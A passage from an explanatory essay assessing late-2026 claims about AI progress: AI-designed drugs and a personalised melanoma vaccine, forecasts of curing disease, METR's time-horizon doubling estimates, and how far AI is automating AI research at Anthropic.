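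Early results suggest that AI designs safer molecules but does not yet choose better targets. Dubach reports that 80 to 90 percent of AI-designed drugs have passed phase 1, compared with a historical 40 to 65 percent. In phase 2, which tests whether a drug works, their success rate has been about 40 percent, the same as for other drugs by his count. The phase 2 figure is based on only about ten drugs, all from older AI systems, so it is weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do.

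### The melanoma vaccine

The biggest cancer news that autumn was intismeran, a vaccine from Moderna and Merck for people who already have melanoma. Each patient gets a different version. After surgeons remove the tumour, a laboratory compares its DNA with the patient's healthy DNA. An algorithm then picks up to 34 neoantigens, altered proteins found only on the cancer cells. The vaccine carries instructions for making fragments of these proteins, and the patient's immune system learns to attack any remaining cells that display them.

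Since a tumour can lose one neoantigen and survive, aiming at 34 is another version of giving several drugs at once. The phase 3 trial compared the vaccine plus Keytruda, an existing immune drug, with Keytruda alone in 1,137 patients. As Steinzor (2026), in *Merck, Moderna Cancer Vaccine Cuts Melanoma Recurrence Risk by 42%*, reports:

- The vaccine reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 42 percent.
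- After two years, 82 percent of patients who got it were alive without a recurrence, compared with 70 percent of the others.
- During the first six months, while patients were still receiving the vaccine, it made no difference. The whole benefit came later.
- It was too early to say whether the vaccine helped people live longer.

For every 100 patients treated, the vaccine prevented a recurrence or death in about 12 during the first two years, but 18 others still had a recurrence or died. That is a large benefit but well short of a cure for melanoma. The benefit also took time to appear. An analysis at six months would have suggested that the vaccine was useless, which shows the danger of stopping a trial early.

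An earlier phase 2 trial had 157 patients, according to BioSpace's *Moderna's mRNA-based melanoma vaccine shows encouraging 5-year survival*. Merck (2026) announced that after five years the vaccine had reduced the risk of recurrence or death by 49 percent, and that the death rate was about half as high with the vaccine as without it. But so few patients had died that the true effect on deaths could be anywhere from an 83 percent reduction to a 35 percent increase.

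Many technology enthusiasts credited AI with the vaccine. Moderna does use AI to select each patient's neoantigens, and the treatment would be hard to deliver to thousands of people without it. But people came up with the idea and developed the mRNA technology that carries the instructions, so Transformer rightly calls it a stretch to say that AI discovered the vaccine. The first trial began in 2017. Transformer dates it to September 2022, which can't be right if patients in a later phase had been followed for five years by June 2026. If approval comes in 2027, as Live in the Future expects, a treatment that succeeded at every stage will have taken ten years to go from first patient to market.

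The method may work for other cancers. Merck and Moderna are running nine phase 2 and 3 trials, including three phase 3 trials in lung cancer. BioNTech and Genentech tested a similar vaccine on 16 people after surgery for pancreatic cancer. Eight developed an immune response, and they stayed free of cancer for longer than the other eight. That is encouraging for such a deadly disease, but the responders may simply have been healthier to begin with, and only a larger randomised trial can rule that out.

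### Amodei's forecast and the reaction to it

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a former biologist, has made the best-known forecast about AI and disease. In a post on X in the summer of 2026, quoted by Huffington, he wrote that it would be possible to cure most human disease in "~5-10 years". *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in November he told potential investors that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that AI might help cure all disease within a decade or so.

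Amodei gave his reasons in June. He expects AI to produce many more and better drug candidates, as well as entirely new kinds of treatment. He also argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that testing can become much faster. Drugs with larger effects need smaller trials, AI models could replace some animal and dosing studies, and regulators could accept more surrogate endpoints. He estimates that drugs now spend seven to eight years in the regulatory pipeline, partly because regulators assume most of them won't work.

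Doctors and drug-company executives reacted to the November version with disbelief. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects many of their replies. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who is optimistic about AI in medicine, called curing all these diseases within ten years "impossible". Dave Ricks, who runs Eli Lilly, wrote that "the map of biology is still largely a blank page" and expects steady, incremental progress. Jeff Leiden of Vertex Pharmaceuticals was ruder. *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?* (Shrivastav) reports that Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms on a task involving 10,000 compounds, and that none had produced a viable drug independently. It isn't clear when Vertex did this, which matters a lot because the models change every few months.

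Both sides have money at stake. Amodei was selling shares in Anthropic when he made the November forecast, and the executives sell the medicines that his cures would replace. But the executives have direct experience of drug trials, and they aren't hostile to AI. Chris Boshoff, Pfizer's chief scientific officer, says the company uses AI for everything, and hopes to double the number of promising drugs that it can test successfully in late-stage trials.

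Seven years of human testing would fit within Amodei's ten-year timeline. The most common argument against him, which Newsroom America attributes to MIT Technology Review, is that this testing makes the timeline impossible. That follows only if most of the necessary drugs don't exist yet and most candidates will fail, which is very plausible for cancer. Suppose that each of 200 cancers needed a combination of three new drugs. Regulators approve perhaps 15 new cancer drugs a year, so approving 600 would take 40 years. Some drugs work against many cancers, which would reduce the total, but to finish in ten years the approval rate would still have to rise several times over almost immediately.

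### Could trials go much faster?

Amodei's supporters have several ideas for raising that rate, including simulating patients. A synthetic control arm, for example, uses a model or the records of past patients in place of the people who would have received the old treatment. It could halve the number of patients a trial has to recruit. It would not shorten the follow-up, and it could introduce a bias, because people who join trials tend to be healthier than those who don't. That bias would hardly matter if a drug cured nearly everyone with a usually fatal disease, but it could exceed the benefit of a drug that helps only modestly.

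Simulating the treated patients as well would save far more time, but biologists still can't predict many simple things. For example, according to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, nobody knows whether a bacterium given a plant gene will make a working protein until they try it. A superhuman AI might well need fewer experiments to build a good model of a tumour, but it would have to check the model against patients before a regulator could sensibly trust it.

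Another idea is to run more experiments in parallel. A thousand small trials take no longer than one, if there are enough patients and doctors. This wouldn't make any single drug arrive sooner, but it would help researchers find the good ones. The scientist Ruxandra Teslo, whose views Transformer describes, wants more and faster early trials for this reason. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* adds that these trials teach researchers how a drug and a disease behave in the human body, which is information that AI lacks. Amodei would rather regulators required less testing. Teslo replies that a drug that is more likely to work still takes just as long to prove. She is right about likelihood, but a drug with a bigger effect can be proven sooner, because fewer deaths have to occur in the trial before the effect is clear.

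Both call for better surrogate endpoints. Blood tests that find traces of tumour DNA are a promising candidate, because they can detect a relapse months before a scan does. To validate such a test, researchers must show that drugs which improve the result also lengthen lives, and that requires trials that follow patients long enough to record deaths. Stored blood samples from old trials could supply some of the data now. For a new type of treatment, the first trials would still take as long as they do today.

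Regulatory reform could help without lowering standards. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) proposes that regulators state which uncertainty each test is meant to resolve, accept a validated model or a smaller study if it can resolve that uncertainty, and require a randomised trial only when nothing else can. This would save the most time for very effective drugs, so if Amodei is right about how good the drugs will be, he is more likely to be right about how fast they arrive.

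Together, these measures could plausibly bring several new cures by 2036, possibly including a few drugs already in trials. Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a cancer-drug company and whose post Marcus reproduces, thinks a realistic goal is to make advanced cancer a chronic condition, like HIV. Curing most patients with each common cancer by 2036 would require discoveries against dozens of diseases within about five years, and nearly all the resulting treatments would have to get through testing as fast as imatinib did.

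Even a complete set of cures would not eliminate cancer right away. A vaccine that prevents most cervical cancer has been available since 2006, yet the disease still kills about 350,000 people a year, mostly in poorer countries. In the summer, Amodei forecast that curing most disease would be possible, whereas the November forecast was that the diseases would be gone, which requires treating everyone.

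Amodei's forecasts have deadlines, so they can be proved wrong. If, in late 2036, pancreatic cancer still kills most people who get it, his November forecast will have failed. Ismail's prediction has no deadline, so the same result wouldn't disprove it. Amodei's argument also doesn't depend on AI solving mathematics first, so he could be right about cancer even if Ismail is wrong about mathematics.

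## What "doubling every 10 weeks" could mean

A quantity that doubles every 10 weeks doubles 5.2 times a year, and 2^5.2 is about 37. Modest differences in the doubling time soon produce enormous differences in the result:

| Doubling time | Growth in 1 year | Growth in 2 years | Growth in 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks | 37× | 1,400× | 70 million× |
| 4 months | 8× | 64× | 33,000× |
| 7 months | 3.3× | 11× | 380× |

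Ismail was already using a similar figure in April 2026. *The Dozen Doublings* (Tamati, 2026) summarises a conversation in which Ismail gave doubling times of 8 to 10 weeks for AI, 9 months for drones and 22 months for solar energy. Even the range for AI is wide, since doubling every 10 weeks means about 37-fold growth in a year and doubling every 8 weeks means about 90-fold. The summary doesn't include a measure of AI capability, so the only way to test the figure is to look for a measure that fits it.

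### How METR measures a time horizon

The best-known doubling time in AI comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests what AI agents can do on their own. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced its method, which has four steps:

1. **Collect tasks.** The researchers used 170, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest takes a person a few seconds (picking out one type of file from a list of four) and the longest takes 30 hours. A program can score every answer.
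2. **Time people.** Professionals with about five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the average time of the successful attempts. The researchers had to estimate it for 21 tasks.
3. **Test the AI.** Each model tried each task about eight times.
4. **Fit a curve.** The curve gives the model's chance of success on a task of any length.

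The formula for the curve is

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. If β is 1 and the horizon is two hours, the model should succeed 80 percent of the time on half-hour tasks and 20 percent of the time on eight-hour tasks.

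A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, and AI agents usually finish them much faster. An agent's success rate also varies between two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third and always failed on another third.

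Kwa and colleagues plotted each model's horizon against its release date. The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in April 2025. On the best-fitting trend, the horizon doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this trend more than any single horizon, because tasks that are too easy lengthen every model's horizon but have little effect on the doubling time.

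### From seven months to 3.6

Later estimates of the doubling time are shorter, partly because they give more weight to recent models. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. When METR enlarged its collection of tasks in January 2026, its estimate for the period since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

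METR published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, or just under 16 weeks, and recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person a working week. Doubling at that rate gives tenfold growth in a year, while doubling every 10 weeks, Ismail's figure, would give nearly four times as much.

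Errors in the human timings probably don't explain the gap. For example, METR's averages leave out failed attempts, which makes hard tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis with allowances for such problems. It found that the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers, those tasks would look too short and the true doubling time would be closer to Ismail's, but this possible bias remains untested.

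### Where 10 weeks could have come from

METR's original paper includes a 10-week figure. As a check, Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of bugs from real open-source software. On those tasks, the horizon doubled about every 70 days from late 2023 through 2024.

They suspected that this was too fast. The task lengths in SWE-bench are estimates of how long an engineer who already knew the code would need, and they are especially low for the easiest bugs. Suppose a weak model can fix bugs that take an outsider 20 minutes, and a later model can fix bugs that take 80 minutes, which is two doublings. If the estimates put the easy bugs at 5 minutes and the hard ones at 80, the same progress looks like four doublings. SWE-bench can't be used to check whether the trend continued, because the best models now solve nearly all of it.

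People have repeated the number without this caveat. In a Stanford lecture in autumn 2025, the computer scientist Andrew Ng showed a slide that gave the doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do as seven months, and as about 70 days "for AI coding". The slide gives no source, but both numbers match the METR paper. The contrast is misleading, because the seven-month figure also comes mainly from software tasks. Ismail may have picked up the number from Ng or someone else who repeated it, in which case his claim about AI in general is based on a result about one set of bugs.

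He could also have reached a similar figure by comparing two models. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives horizons for three Claude models: about 4 minutes for Opus 3 in March 2024, 90 minutes for Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. The first increase is a factor of 22.5, or about 4.5 doublings in a year, one every 11.6 weeks. The second is a factor of 8, or three doublings in a year, one every four months.

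Other endpoints give different doubling times. GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, also had a horizon of about 4 minutes, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026). *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and that Opus 4.6 came out only two and a half months later.

| From | To | Time between | Doublings | Doubling time |
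|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (4 minutes) | Sonnet 3.7 (90 minutes) | 2 years | 4.5 | 23 weeks |
| Opus 3 (4 minutes) | Sonnet 3.7 (90 minutes) | 1 year | 4.5 | 12 weeks |
| Sonnet 3.7 (90 minutes) | Opus 4.6 (12 hours) | 1 year | 3 | 17 weeks |
| Opus 4.5 (5 hours) | Opus 4.6 (12 hours) | 2.5 months | 1.3 | 9 weeks |

The last comparison was available in March 2026 and falls within the range Ismail gave in April, although there is no evidence that he used it. It is also by far the least reliable, because the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The true doubling time between those two models could have been anything from three weeks to more than two years.

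The jump from 4 to 90 minutes has a different problem. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, estimated how hard each METR task is for AI from which models solved it. Difficulty mostly rises steadily with each doubling of the time a task takes humans, but it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so a slightly better model can move through that range quickly. Nearly three of the 4.5 doublings between Opus 3 and Sonnet 3.7 fall within it, so the 12-week figure exaggerates how much Claude improved that year. Nguyen and Fithian's correction changes this stretch, but the long-run trend is still exponential.

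### Points, chips and prices

METR's measure covers a narrow range of work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has a broader one, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score per model. But a score on this index can't meaningfully double, because the zero point is arbitrary. The method estimates a capability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark, and predicts results from the gap between them, so adding 100 to every capability and difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Epoch originally set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, but could just as well have chosen 30 and 50. Celsius also has an arbitrary zero, which is why 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10. Scores on the index can still meaningfully rise by ten points, or rise twice as fast as they did last year.

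A time horizon can double because it is a length of time, with a true zero. But in METR's formula, the logarithm of the horizon corresponds to an index score, and a logarithm rises by the same amount with every doubling. The same progress could therefore appear as an exponential curve in hours or a straight line in points. Saying that capability is doubling sounds more dramatic than saying that it is rising steadily, even if both descriptions are correct.

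Computing power does double, but much more slowly than every 10 weeks. The new AI computing capacity that companies add worldwide doubles every nine months, according to Epoch AI. Shimabukuro (2026) reports in ETC Journal that Epoch found the computing used to train the leading models has grown four- to five-fold a year since 2010, which means doubling every five or six months.

Price fits Ismail's figure best. Shimabukuro reports that Epoch also measured how fast the price of a fixed level of performance falls, and found rates from 9-fold to 900-fold a year depending on the task, with a median of about 50-fold. A price that falls 50-fold in a year halves about every nine weeks. In that sense, what a dollar buys in AI has been doubling at close to the rate Ismail gives, and his book is about quantities like capability per dollar.

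If that's what he meant, the figure is roughly right but gives less support to his prediction. A falling price doesn't by itself give AI new abilities. It makes attempts cheaper, which helps more with proofs than with cancer drugs, because drugs still need trials.

### Whether progress sped up in 2026

In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast the longest time horizon that any model would have by the end of the year. The old seven-month trend pointed to a little under 20 hours. Cotra's median was 24 hours, with a 20 percent chance of more than 40. By early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative. METR's November result of about a working week is near the top of her range, so progress was evidently faster than the old trend.

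Whether it was also faster than in 2025 is harder to tell, because METR was running out of hard tasks. To estimate a model's 50 percent horizon, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. When a model solves almost everything, the estimate depends on a handful of the longest tasks, and the human times for many of those are guesses. In May, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, and it warned that its tasks couldn't reliably measure longer horizons. The November update added much longer tasks, which may account for part of any change since spring.

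A rough check counts against Ismail's figure. If the horizon was 12 hours in early March and doubled every 10 weeks, it would have reached about 155 hours, or nearly four working weeks, by 20 November. The reported figure was about one working week. This check isn't decisive, because the 12-hour estimate was uncertain and GPT-6 Astra was no longer the newest model by November.

The companies' unreleased models may be improving faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities at Anthropic had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling the pace would cut a four-month doubling time to about nine weeks. But METR based its estimate mainly on an internal version of the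 Epoch index, and nobody has shown that time horizons sped up by the same factor.

### Longer tasks and usefulness

Even an accurate doubling time for the horizon wouldn't show that AI becomes twice as useful with each doubling. Models fail half their attempts at tasks as long as the 50 percent horizon. In the original study, the tasks that models completed 80 percent of the time were four to six times shorter. A 50 percent success rate wouldn't be acceptable to a hospital, though it may be enough for someone who can easily check the result.

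METR's testers were also new to each task, so they took longer than people who do such work regularly would. When Kwa and colleagues timed people on real problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. A job that takes an outsider eight hours might take the person who normally does it about 30 to 90 minutes.

The gap is larger on real work inside AI companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's results with figures OpenAI and Google published for their own research tasks. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figure and 41 times longer than Google's. OpenAI's figure grew more slowly between June and October than the extrapolated horizons, so that gap was widening.

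Judgment seems to be a large part of the difference. METR's November update included some tasks that no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

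It is better to measure usefulness directly. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave people eight hours to make a program for training AI run faster, with help from a randomly assigned model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. That is a big gain from one upgrade, but on a single task of the kind AI does best.

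Usefulness can also grow faster than the horizon. An agent that can do 90 percent of a job may save little time if a person has to redo the work to finish it. A small improvement that lets the agent finish alone could then save all of that person's time. Mathematics may have crossed such a threshold in 2026, since only a complete proof settles a conjecture.

### Why the trend may not last

A doubling time summarises past data, and growth will continue at that rate only if its causes do. The time horizon grew because companies bought more chips, found better training methods and spent more on teaching models to act as agents. Growth in computing has already slowed. Epoch AI reports that additions of computing capacity grew about sixfold in 2023 but only 2.5-fold a year since. For the horizon to keep growing tenfold a year, better methods have to make up for the slower growth in computing.

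Anthropic acknowledges that its exponential curves may be S-curves, which rise quickly at first and then level off. It thinks this unlikely because nothing it measures has slowed yet. But the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential. METR explains that when it fits an S-curve to its data, tiny differences in the measurements lead to very different ceilings. The lack of a slowdown so far is therefore weak evidence about when one might come.

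The trend could also get faster. Kwa and colleagues mentioned the automation of AI research as a possible cause, and their seven-month trend has already proved too slow. Under that trend, the first model with a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would arrive in about mid-2029. But going from a horizon of one working week in November 2026 to one working month takes only about two more doublings, which would happen by around June 2027 at METR's latest rate, or April at Ismail's.

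Extrapolating much further becomes meaningless. If it doubled every 10 weeks, a one-week horizon would reach about 27 working years by November 2028, and no one could time people on tasks that long. Nguyen and Fithian also point out that difficulty may not keep rising with task length at the same rate beyond about a day. Longer tasks might be much harder for AI, or only slightly harder, as between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty stays flat.

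Whether Ismail's "soon" is right depends less on the exact doubling time than on how many doublings are needed. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, which would take just under two years at his rate, three years at METR's latest rate and nearly six at the original seven-month rate. Many people would call any of those soon, but nobody knows whether a thousandfold increase in the time horizon for software tasks would be enough to prove the Hodge conjecture.

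## What "85 percent of the way" to self-improvement could mean

Ismail said that recursive self-improvement was about 85 percent of the way there, but people disagree about what the term means. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that can design and build its own successor without human help, and wrote in mid-2026 that "we are not there yet". Linch's primer *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (2026), which urges governments to consider slowing AI down, uses the term for a process that has already begun and places the field in the "early-to-middle stages". Neither assessment seems close to 85 percent, but the figure might still be right for some narrower measure.

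### Four degrees of self-improvement

AI can contribute to its own development to very different degrees:

1. AI is a tool. Researchers ask a model for a piece of code or an explanation and do the rest themselves.
2. AI does most of the coding. People decide what the code should do and review it.
3. AI runs whole experiments. A person supplies a question and a way to score the answers, and agents think up hypotheses, test them and report back.
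4. AI runs the research. It chooses the questions, judges the results and builds its successor without people.

Only the fourth is recursive self-improvement in Anthropic's sense, though the first three can already speed up the work a great deal.

Much of the published evidence concerns Anthropic, which went from the first degree to the second in little more than a year. Before Anthropic released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its shared software. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 percent.

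Anthropic published its first example of the third degree in April 2026. Its agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters because people may one day have to supervise AI more capable than they are. A score of 0 percent meant doing no better than the weak supervisor alone, and 100 percent meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in a week. The agents reached 97 percent after 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computing.

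The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. A score helps agents much as a proof checker does. The result also didn't carry over cleanly to full-size models.

No laboratory is known to have reached the fourth degree. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. Even on that aggressive forecast, people were still in charge of the research in late 2026.

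### What might be at 85 percent

Ismail's source for the figure is unknown. Several published numbers come close to it, but they measure different things:

| What the percentage might measure | Nearest figure from Anthropic | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code that Claude wrote | More than 80% | May 2026 |
| Most open-ended coding tasks that Claude completed | 76% | May 2026 |
| Working time saved, from staff estimates | 75% | March 2026 |
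| Working time saved, from staff estimates | 92% | October 2026 |

The share of code written by AI is the most likely source of the figure. It was already above 80 percent in May and had been rising, so someone could reasonably have put it at 85 percent by October. But writing code is only part of research. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

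Thomas Kwa, the lead author of METR's original paper on time horizons, tried to estimate the gain using several standard economic models, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). All of the models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher at Anthropic gets done. The real gain is smaller if Claude writes longer code than people do for the same job. This is Kwa's own opinion, and some colleagues at METR disagree.

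The 76 percent is a success rate on the hardest category of coding task, where the engineer doesn't know what the answer looks like. It had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, so it too may have passed 85 percent by October. A Claude model judged whether each session had succeeded. The rate covers only tasks that people chose to give to Claude, so it could be very high even if they kept the most important work for themselves. Anthropic gives no figure for the share of all research tasks that Claude does.

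The figures for time saved come from asking employees how much more they get done with AI. When Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams in March, the median answer was four times as much, which means each piece of work takes 75 percent less time. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the average answer from staff in informal Slack polls in October was about 12 times, a saving of 92 percent. A saving of 85 percent corresponds to 6.7 times, so by its employees' estimates, Anthropic passed Ismail's figure between March and October.

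Such estimates are unreliable. In an experiment that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them 19 percent slower. METR (2026) later criticised a different Anthropic staff survey for its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. Better measurements are hard to get. When METR (2026) tried to repeat its experiment with newer tools, many programmers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, even part of the time. The results therefore probably left out the people AI helped most. METR thinks AI was helping programmers more by early 2026 than a year before, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more.

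Ismail may instead have meant progress along a list of milestones. The percentage would then depend on which milestones the list's author chose and how much each one counts. A laboratory that has reached the third of the four degrees above has completed 75 percent of the steps, but it may have done less than half the work, because the last step may be harder than the other three combined.

Anthropic's safety policy contains a more concrete milestone, "dramatic acceleration". According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), a model developer reaches it when capabilities are advancing, or about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research, rather than faster growth in computing, must also be a plausible cause of the speedup. In early November Anthropic told prospective investors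 that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

### Why the remaining 15 percent matters

In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. If AI takes over a share p of the work and does it s times as fast, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s).

If a research project used to need 100 days of work and AI can do 85 of them ten times as fast, those 85 days shrink to 8.5. People still need 15 days for the rest, so the whole project takes 23.5 days, which is 4.3 times as fast as before. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 15 days, so the total speed-up can't exceed 6.7 times.

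| Share of the work AI does | AI is 10 times as fast | AI is 100 times as fast | AI is instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |
| 85% | 4.3× | 6.3× | 6.7× |
| 95% | 6.9× | 17× | 20× |
| 99% | 9.2× | 50× | 100× |

Going from 85 to 99 percent raises the ceiling 15-fold, more than all the gains up to 85 percent, even though "85 percent of the way" sounds as if most of the effect has already arrived.

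The share p also has to be a share of the time the work used to take, and none of the published percentages measures that directly. If researchers spent 40 percent of their time writing code, and AI now writes 85 percent of that code, then p is only 0.34 and research can speed up by a factor of at most about 1.5. If Ismail's figure is about code, it is compatible with a fairly modest effect on research.

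Superhuman performance on one step can also have little effect on the whole project. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. But if this sort of tuning used to take a tenth of a project's time, a model that did it instantly would shorten the project by only 10 percent.

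Amdahl's formula assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, which they don't. One Anthropic researcher told METR that staff used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. Claude also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April it made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of software error by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years. Counting that as four years saved would be misleading, because the company would never have spent four years on it.

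AI also creates new work for people, because somebody has to check what it produces. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't read code as quickly as Claude writes it. Claude now reviews code too. Anthropic tested the automated reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

By the same formula, AI has to take over at least 92 percent of a fixed set of work to speed it up 12 times, even if it does its part instantly. If Anthropic's employees were right about their own productivity in October, the 85 percent figure was too low.

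### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November METR published the most thorough outside look so far at how much AI is speeding up one company's research. According to Bot Mutiny, METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis. METR neither asked for nor received access to unreleased models, so it worked entirely from records and interviews.

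Most of the team supported the estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and compares October 2026 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025.

The main published evidence is how much faster Anthropic's models gained points on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The answer depends on the analysis:

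- METR's main analysis gives 1.9, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval allows only for errors in the models' scores.
- Other reasonable assumptions, for example about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought that most of them fit the data about equally well.
- Including other companies' models gives 1.4. One explanation is that the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

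METR's result depends partly on its inclusion of models that Anthropic never released. It dated each model from the day most employees could use it. Mowshowitz notes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, when Mythos appeared, and otherwise kept the same pace. A lasting change of pace looks more likely when the internal models are included. But Anthropic's progress was rather slow before late 2025, which would make any later speed-up look bigger than it was.

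METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It thinks that factors other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, and one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80 percent of the increase. The simplest reading is that progress was 2 times the old rate with AI and would have been about 1.2 times without it. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on this. METR's 80 percent is close to Ismail's 85 percent, but METR published it more than three weeks after he spoke, and it estimates how much of the speed-up AI caused, not how much of the research AI does.

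Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety.

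However, METR kept control of its conclusions, and Mowshowitz reports that its team had not expected much acceleration. In a short review, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) stresses the missing evidence and the wide range of estimates but still considers the main finding significant. That seems right. The published numbers alone show only that progress has probably sped up, and the factor of two depends on trusting METR's judgment of what it saw.

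Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. It wrote in its August risk report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but finds it plausible that those models had crossed its early warning threshold.

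Cotra, who took no part in the assessment, thinks Anthropic has now crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold. If Ismail was measuring progress toward that threshold, 85 percent was, if anything, slightly too low. But a company can double its pace while people still make all the important decisions.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

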